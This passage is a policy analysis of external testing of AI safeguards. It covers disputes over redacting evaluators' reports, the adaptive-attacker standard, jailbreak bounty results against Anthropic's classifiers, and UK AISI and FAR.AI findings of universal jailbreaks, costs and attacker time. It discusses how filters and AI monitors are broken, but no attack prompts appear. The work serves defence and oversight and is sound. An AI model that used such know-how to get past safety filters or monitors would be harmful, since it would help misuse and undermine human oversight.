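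In September, OpenAI had named public safeguards and biological capabilities among the areas for outside assessment, so later phases may cover them. Anthropic's plans come closer to covering misuse. Faculty will do adversarial testing, and SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on weapons. But SecureBio can publish only with approval, and Faculty's terms had not been settled when Anthropic announced METR's terms. The evaluator with the strongest publication rights therefore works mainly on whether models behave as intended, and the weakest known terms apply to work on biological misuse.

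### The arguments over redaction

The best argument for redaction is that criminals could reuse attack details. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that full publication of jailbreak tests would give the public step-by-step instructions for attacking the tested models, and few evaluators dispute this.

Trade secrets are a harder case. Anthropic counts details of its training and computing power among them, and a rival could profit from reading either. Allowing redaction can also give evaluators more access, because a developer that knows it can remove a secret from the report has less reason to hide it from them. A stronger right to publish may therefore lead developers to share less with evaluators, who would then have fewer findings to publish.

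A source with experience of such dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. If a company achieved a jump in capability with a training method that made the model's reasoning harder to read, competitors would want to know the method, and so would anyone worried about the model. Developers also have other reasons to prefer narrower disclosure, since a candid report could affect a stock market listing or a lawsuit. Reuters notes that both companies may be heading for very large listings, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week as the November agreements.

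Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". They may propose a redaction before the developer asks for one.

There are strong reasons to remove attack details, but they justify much less secrecy than many contracts allow. In the invented biology test, the developer would have good reason to remove the prompts, but little reason to remove the result of 31 in 100, the three weeks the team spent, or the fact that nobody tested the account monitoring. A criminal could not learn from these how to get past the filter, but they might encourage one to try, so a short delay for repairs is reasonable. The developer does not need a right of approval over the whole report to remove the prompts or delay publication.

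Someone other than the developer and the evaluator should judge redactions made to protect trade secrets, because readers can't see what was removed. A government institute could read the unredacted report and state whether each redaction fits the agreed grounds. Some developers already share details of their filters with the British and American institutes, so this would add little risk.

### Two approaches to disclosing limits

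The Canadian department's proposals on what evaluators should share start from maximum transparency. At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. They should also give the statistical uncertainty. In the department's example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. By the same calculation, 31 successes in 100 attempts would give roughly 23% to 41%, but only if the attempts were a fair sample of similar attacks.

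The department distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more, including jailbreak methods, under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it. Even when evaluators withhold a dataset of dangerous questions, they should describe how they built and checked it.

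Unlike the developers' contracts, these proposals let the evaluator decide what to withhold, and they limit the grounds to misuse, safety and the validity of future tests, which excludes a developer's trade secrets. Reports would be much fuller under these terms, but the department is advising evaluators on good practice and does not explain how they could persuade a developer to agree to them.

Apollo Research, by contrast, starts with material it has already agreed to protect. Under its general norms, it gives sensitive information to as few people as practical, excludes staff with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. Its agreement with OpenAI lets the company withhold evidence for reasons the Canadian department doesn't mention, and Apollo relies on its right to describe the resulting damage.

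Developers would more readily accept Apollo's approach, and it could be added to almost any testing contract now. It works well when little evidence is withheld. If OpenAI withheld most of the evidence, Apollo could say so, but the public would know little more about the models than before. The Canadian idea of separate audiences would help then, since an institute could see evidence that the public couldn't.

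### What contracts and reports would settle

Some of the dispute is about contract terms that the companies could publish without revealing secrets about a model. OpenAI says it isn't seeking approval over full reports, but its earlier contract extracts required written approval for research publications. The publication clauses of the November agreements would show whether it has dropped that requirement and how it now defines confidential information. Anthropic could publish the categories in which it may redact METR's work and any deadline for doing so.

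Apollo's reports should be an early test of disclosure. If the four months of work began soon after the announcement, they will end around March 2027. Readers can then count the questions Apollo could not assess and the attestations OpenAI refused. A promptly published report that listed several of each, followed by another invitation from OpenAI, would be good evidence that the right to explain limits holds in practice.

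A report with none would be harder to interpret. OpenAI might have been open about everything, or Apollo might have avoided asking for things it expected OpenAI to refuse. Similarly, METR has the right to challenge redactions at Anthropic, but a year without a public challenge could mean that every redaction was fair or that METR didn't want to damage a relationship it needs.

A record of changes would help distinguish these cases. The evaluator would keep its first full draft, every comment from the developer and the reason for each edit, and give them to a government institute with the final report. Suppose the developer had asked for 40 changes, of which 25 corrected errors, 10 removed attack details and 5 softened conclusions. The institute could publish those numbers without revealing the text, and could also say whether the evaluator had accepted the five changes that softened conclusions.

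## Whether external testing can match an adaptive attacker

A red team that is free to publish may have no successful attack to report. Security researchers consider the defence properly tested only if people who knew how it worked designed attacks against it and kept revising them.

### How the standard developed

The AI version of this standard comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A small change to a picture of a road sign can make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers proposed defences, and others quickly broke most of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues blamed much of this failure on poor evaluations and explained how to do better ones in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

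A defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one nobody can prove the defender wrong. For example, "our filter is robust" is too vague to test, but a red team could refute the claim that the filter stops a trained chemist with an ordinary account and 200 hours.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The design of an AI filter is a poor secret because replacing a filter takes far longer than changing a key, and attackers can learn about the design from what the filter blocks.

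The evaluator then has to ask what could defeat this particular defence. Running well-known attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them to older defences. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as the best attack requires.

If a system fails once in a billion random tries, a tester who makes a million random tries has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An adaptive attacker doesn't try inputs at random, so she may find the failure in an afternoon.

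Evaluators should also test their own attacks. If doubling the effort uncovers more ways to break the system, they stopped too early the first time. If an attack fails even on a deliberately weakened system, the attack is probably at fault, and its failure on the real system is weak evidence that the system is secure.

By 2020 nearly all newly published defences included some kind of adaptive evaluation, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Many defenders had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence but had not adapted it to their own. The successful attacks used familiar tools and were simpler than those the defenders had tried. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues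 concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

Given this result, a developer can mislead readers by truthfully writing in a system card that outsiders carried out "adaptive red-teaming" when they only ran last year's adaptive attacks. Readers need to know what the testers changed after studying the new safeguard.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the standard to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions that take over AI agents. They broke all twelve, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of the defences had reported rates near zero.

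One study used automated attacks and a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. On one selection of tasks, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This is a good reason to use both human and automated attacks, but it doesn't show that a typical red-teamer beats a program, because it compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

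Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, and most of the defences came from published research. Large developers combine several layers of defence and also monitor accounts, so these attack success rates don't apply to commercial products. But Nasr and colleagues also argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and only after a serious attempt to break it, which is true of commercial products too.

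### What testers would need, and what they get

An external team can match an adaptive attacker only if it knows how the safeguard works, has a realistic attack budget and enough skill, is free to change its methods, and can attack again after repairs.

Knowing exactly how a defence works can help an attacker considerably. It raised Nasr and colleagues' success rate against one of the twelve defences from 76% to 95%. They urge companies to give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. The EU Code doesn't expressly entitle evaluators to know how filters are designed, and the White House commitments and Accord don't cover the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared such details with the British and American institutes, but most other testers have had to guess.

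The EU Code's example of 20 business days gives one tester about 160 working hours, while SecureBio's four days with Astra gave about 32. Judging whether either is enough to match a criminal requires an estimate of how much time the criminal would spend, which the Code leaves to the developer.

Contracts often limit the choice of method. OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, asked for a single prompt, so a participant could not win with an attack that needed a long conversation, though a criminal could still use one. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study of AI monitors, the systems that check models for misbehaviour, and found that the choice of attack strategy can make an evaluation misleading. A developer that picks the strategy therefore has some control over the result, even if it plays no part in writing the report.

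A tester's skill is hard to certify. Someone could meet the expertise criteria in the EU Code or the Illinois act without ever having defeated a safeguard. A record of defeating safeguards or a trial on a deliberately weakened system would be better evidence of skill.

Attackers can try again after a developer fixes a flaw, but testers often can't. Brundage and colleagues propose a new review after each major change or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between. Neither Illinois's yearly audit nor the EU Code, which exempts "similarly safe" models, guarantees this. UK AISI's continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI is closer to the repeated rounds of attack and repair that the standard calls for, but it depends on both companies' consent.

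### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an external team attacks a safeguard for 100 hours and finds no break. Assume for now that the team finds breaks at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in 100 hours is then e^(−100r). If r were 0.03, or 3 breaks per 100 hours, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%.

The clean result therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 breaks per 100 hours. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under 3. At the upper end, outsiders who spent 1,000 hours on the same safeguard would find about 30 breaks, any one of which would be enough for a criminal. Many of these breaks might exploit the same flaw.

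The same calculation gives the following limits for longer tests:

| Test with no break | Highest rate it leaves possible | Breaks that 1,000 outside hours could still yield |
|---|---|---|
| Three testers for 4 days (96 hours) | 3.1 per 100 hours | About 31 |
| Three testers for 20 days (480 hours) | 0.6 per 100 hours | About 6 |
| 1,700 hours | 0.18 per 100 hours | About 2 |
| 3,000 hours | 0.1 per 100 hours | About 1 |

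Even in the last row, a determined attacker has a good chance of success. If finding a break took 1,000 hours on average, someone who worked that long would succeed about 63% of the time. To show that this attacker had at most a 10% chance, a team would need to test for roughly 28,000 hours without finding a break, which is about 14 people working full time for a year.

These figures assume that the rate stays constant, that later attackers have the same skill and access as the testers, and that the system doesn't change. The first assumption fails for adaptive attackers because they learn. Suppose a break takes about 30 hours of building on earlier failures. Ten testers working separately for ten hours each would spend 100 hours and find nothing, while one attacker could succeed within a week. A report should therefore give both the total hours and the longest time that any person or close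 team spent on one line of attack.

Attackers may differ from the testers. Anyone can try to attack a public product, and one exceptionally skilled person can publish a method that others can use. Attackers can also wait for better tools, including next year's AI models.

Some of the errors overstate the attacker's chances. Testers find the easiest flaws first, so the rate of discovery may fall once the developer has repaired those. An external team with a filter's design and scores may also work much faster than a criminal without them. If such a team found no flaws, that would be stronger evidence than the table suggests.

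### Anthropic's bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed published figures on outsiders' attempts to break a commercial developer's safeguards. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a prototype system of filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten forbidden questions.

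The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past Anthropic's filters, or more than 3,000 by a cautious estimate from usage logs. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The best attempt got six answers with roughly the same detail as an unprotected model's. One report at first looked like a complete success, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had installed the filters. A criminal could exploit a flaw in either the filters or their installation, so a red team has to attack the whole system.

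The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so it was less practical than later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty tests on an older design and three successors. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Outside effort | High-risk attacks | Attacks that unlocked all eight questions |
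|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| First successor | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper successor | 569,000 queries | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | More than 1,700 hours | Fewest per query | None |

For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues say that unlocking all eight questions required answers similar in detail to an unprotected model's. That sounds stricter than requiring half the detail, so the last column may exaggerate the improvement.

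The third row is the most useful evidence here. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in over half a million queries, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found one in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote.

The change from the first row to the second is less certain than it looks. High-risk attacks per query fell by about half, but there were only 15 in total. If both systems were equally weak and the attacks independent, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new system about a quarter of the time. The rise from 27 hours to 100 depends on a single success and on participants' self-reported hours.

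Still, those times are a useful guide to how long an external test should last. A tester with four days could probably have found the average universal jailbreak in the older design just in time, but would have run out of time long before finding the one that took 100 hours. A tester with the EU Code's 20 days could have found both.

Anthropic's staff chose the questions, ran the tests and wrote both papers, so the tests were not independent even though the participants were external. The footnote counts in the company's favour because it weakened the headline result, and few outsiders could have discovered the breaks if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

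### Results from UK AISI and FAR.AI

UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply in some cases. For one leading system, an expert took 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

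Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute's other results are uneven. It found that basic attacks worked on some recent systems. The same model could also be much easier to break on subjects in which the developer had invested less than in biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that breaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some companies and about five hours for others.

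More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a developer invests in them. If a model can be downloaded, an attacker can remove its trained refusals with few resources and switch off any filters.

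Attack methods also improved in 2026. That February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that every adaptive attack needs careful human work, although people still had to design it. As programs do more of the searching, expert hours will also become a poorer measure of a safeguard's strength. Later that year, the institute's experts again found a universal jailbreak, this time in GPT-5.5.

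In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It tested the models under identical conditions, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Its attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

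That clean result is more informative than most because it comes with a budget. It also shows that two of the four models were much cheaper to break, which a single developer's system card would be unlikely to reveal. But it doesn't mean that an attacker with $15,000 would succeed or that one with $100,000 would fail.

### Successful attacks and clean results

A successful attack is good evidence of weakness even if the test was poor. If a team paid by the developer breaks a filter in two days with an ordinary account, a better-equipped team could presumably break it too. Readers can take the finding seriously without knowing much about the team's independence.

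Successful attacks still need to be checked. Automated graders can mistake a useless answer for a harmful one, so Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand. UK AISI also cautions that a model may comply with a request but give advice that is inaccurate or that a novice couldn't follow. The attack should also test the claim the developer made. If a developer promises only that its filter stops people with ordinary accounts, an attack that requires access to the weights doesn't refute that promise, although it may show that the promise was too narrow.

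A clean result proves little unless the reader knows the conditions. Compare two invented statements in a system card:

- "External experts found no universal jailbreak."
- "Six external testers, each of whom had broken an earlier version, knew the filter's design and chose their own methods. Each spent 160 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, and the best attack unlocked three of eight questions."

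The first statement could describe a single afternoon of testing. From the second, a reader can calculate that 960 hours without a successful attack rule out rates above about one success per 320 hours for attackers like these. The reader can also judge whether real attackers would be better than the testers.

A developer can make a clean result more likely by shortening the test, withholding the filter's design or restricting the methods. An instrument that requires an external test but sets no conditions for it therefore favours the developer that arranges the weakest test. Requiring developers to publish the test conditions would reduce this advantage, even if the law set no minimum.

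### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers can reply that the adaptive standard is too strict. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could work at all, and they say they did not measure how hard it was to break. Real criminals have limited money, skill and patience, so a defence can be worth having even if a more capable attacker could break it.

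This reply has considerable merit. Many people who would misuse a model if it took ten minutes won't spend seven hours on it, and most couldn't invent a new attack. A criminal who sends thousands of dangerous requests to a public product also risks losing accounts. Even Nasr and colleagues consider filters a useful part of a broader defence because they stop less sophisticated attackers.

UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, and somebody will eventually release one without safeguards. But it argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this delay, which some call an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software before criminals can use AI to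 attack it.

One of the reply's two weaknesses is that attackers can share a jailbreak. If the first attacker spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the thousandth can copy it in a few minutes. The safeguard then does little to slow attackers until the developer notices and repairs the flaw. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the first break, but an external test that records only the time to the first break doesn't measure it.

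The cost must also be high for the attackers who matter most. The EU Code describes thieves of model weights with up to €1 million to spend. FAR.AI's $14,000 is little more than 1% of that. It may deter a lone amateur, but a well-funded group planning a biological attack could easily afford it. Such a group might still fail for other reasons, such as a lack of laboratory skill, but a developer can't treat the price of the jailbreak as the main obstacle.

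If safeguards only need to make attacks harder, as the reply holds, external testers need more than a pass or fail result. They have to estimate how much time, money and skill a break requires. That estimate will be too high if the testers are less capable than the attackers or know less about the safeguard, so the case for giving testers good conditions is just as strong under this more modest goal.

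### UK AISI's principles for safeguard evaluations

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a process for deciding whether safeguards against misuse are good enough. The institute recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they must stop and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some keep attackers from using the system at all, some keep users from getting harmful output, and some keep the others effective over time.
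3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming results, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outside critics and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

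The first step meets Carlini and colleagues' demand for a falsifiable claim. The fourth covers retesting, which most policy instruments neglect. The institute published a template of questions alongside the principles, so a regulator could adopt them with little extra work.

The third step is the weakest from an outsider's point of view. A developer can follow it by having its own staff attack the safeguards and asking a third party to read the results. The third party might notice the test was too short, but couldn't discover an attack that nobody tried. The developer also writes the requirement in the first step, and can make the test easier by assuming an unskilled attacker.

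In May 2025 AISI followed the principles with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces a worked example of how to use evidence from safeguard evaluations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. A developer divides that broad claim into smaller, testable ones. The broad claim allows for some successful attacks, as long as the total risk stays below the threshold.

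The example assumes that the developer needs one month to notice a growing risk and change its safeguards before the risk becomes unacceptable. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for each developer's own cautious estimate. This approach addresses the copying problem better than a single time-to-break figure because it accounts for how quickly the developer can respond.

An external team could also test the developer's response. It could use a new jailbreak from ordinary-looking accounts, record how long the developer took to notice, close the accounts and repair the flaw, and then attack the repaired version. If detection took six weeks, an argument that depends on quick detection would fail, no matter how long the team had taken to find the jailbreak. The developer would have to allow the exercise without telling the staff who monitor accounts, and few published contracts appear to provide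 for this.

### A test that would settle the question

An experiment could test whether external testing can match an adaptive attacker. A developer would freeze a version of its safeguards, and an external team would attack it on the usual contract terms and give its result to a government institute in confidence. A second group would then attack the same version with access to the filter's full design, free choice of methods, ten times as many hours and the offer of a large prize. This group would include people with a record of breaking safeguards, whether or not the developer liked them.

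To keep the experiment safe, the developer could train the filter to guard harmless invented facts instead of real weapons knowledge. The second group could then include uninvited researchers, and everyone could publish. But a filter for invented facts may be easier or harder to beat than one for biology, so a vetted team would have to repeat some of the tests on the biology filter.

The key measure is how often the second group breaks a safeguard after the first team has found nothing. This happened with Anthropic's bounty, where participants failed to find a universal jailbreak and outside experts then found one. That case proves that a clean result can mislead, but not how often. If the second group failed to break any of 20 safeguards that had passed the ordinary test, the share of misleading passes would probably be below about 14%, at 95% confidence. With only five safeguards, it could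 be as high as 45%.

Developers could collect rougher evidence without any experiment. For each model, they could publish the hours and conditions of the external test, its result, and the date anyone first confirmed a universal jailbreak of the released version. If models with clean results were usually jailbroken within days, the tests would be too weak. If those models resisted skilled attackers for months, developers would have a good case that their testers nearly match the attackers they need to stop.
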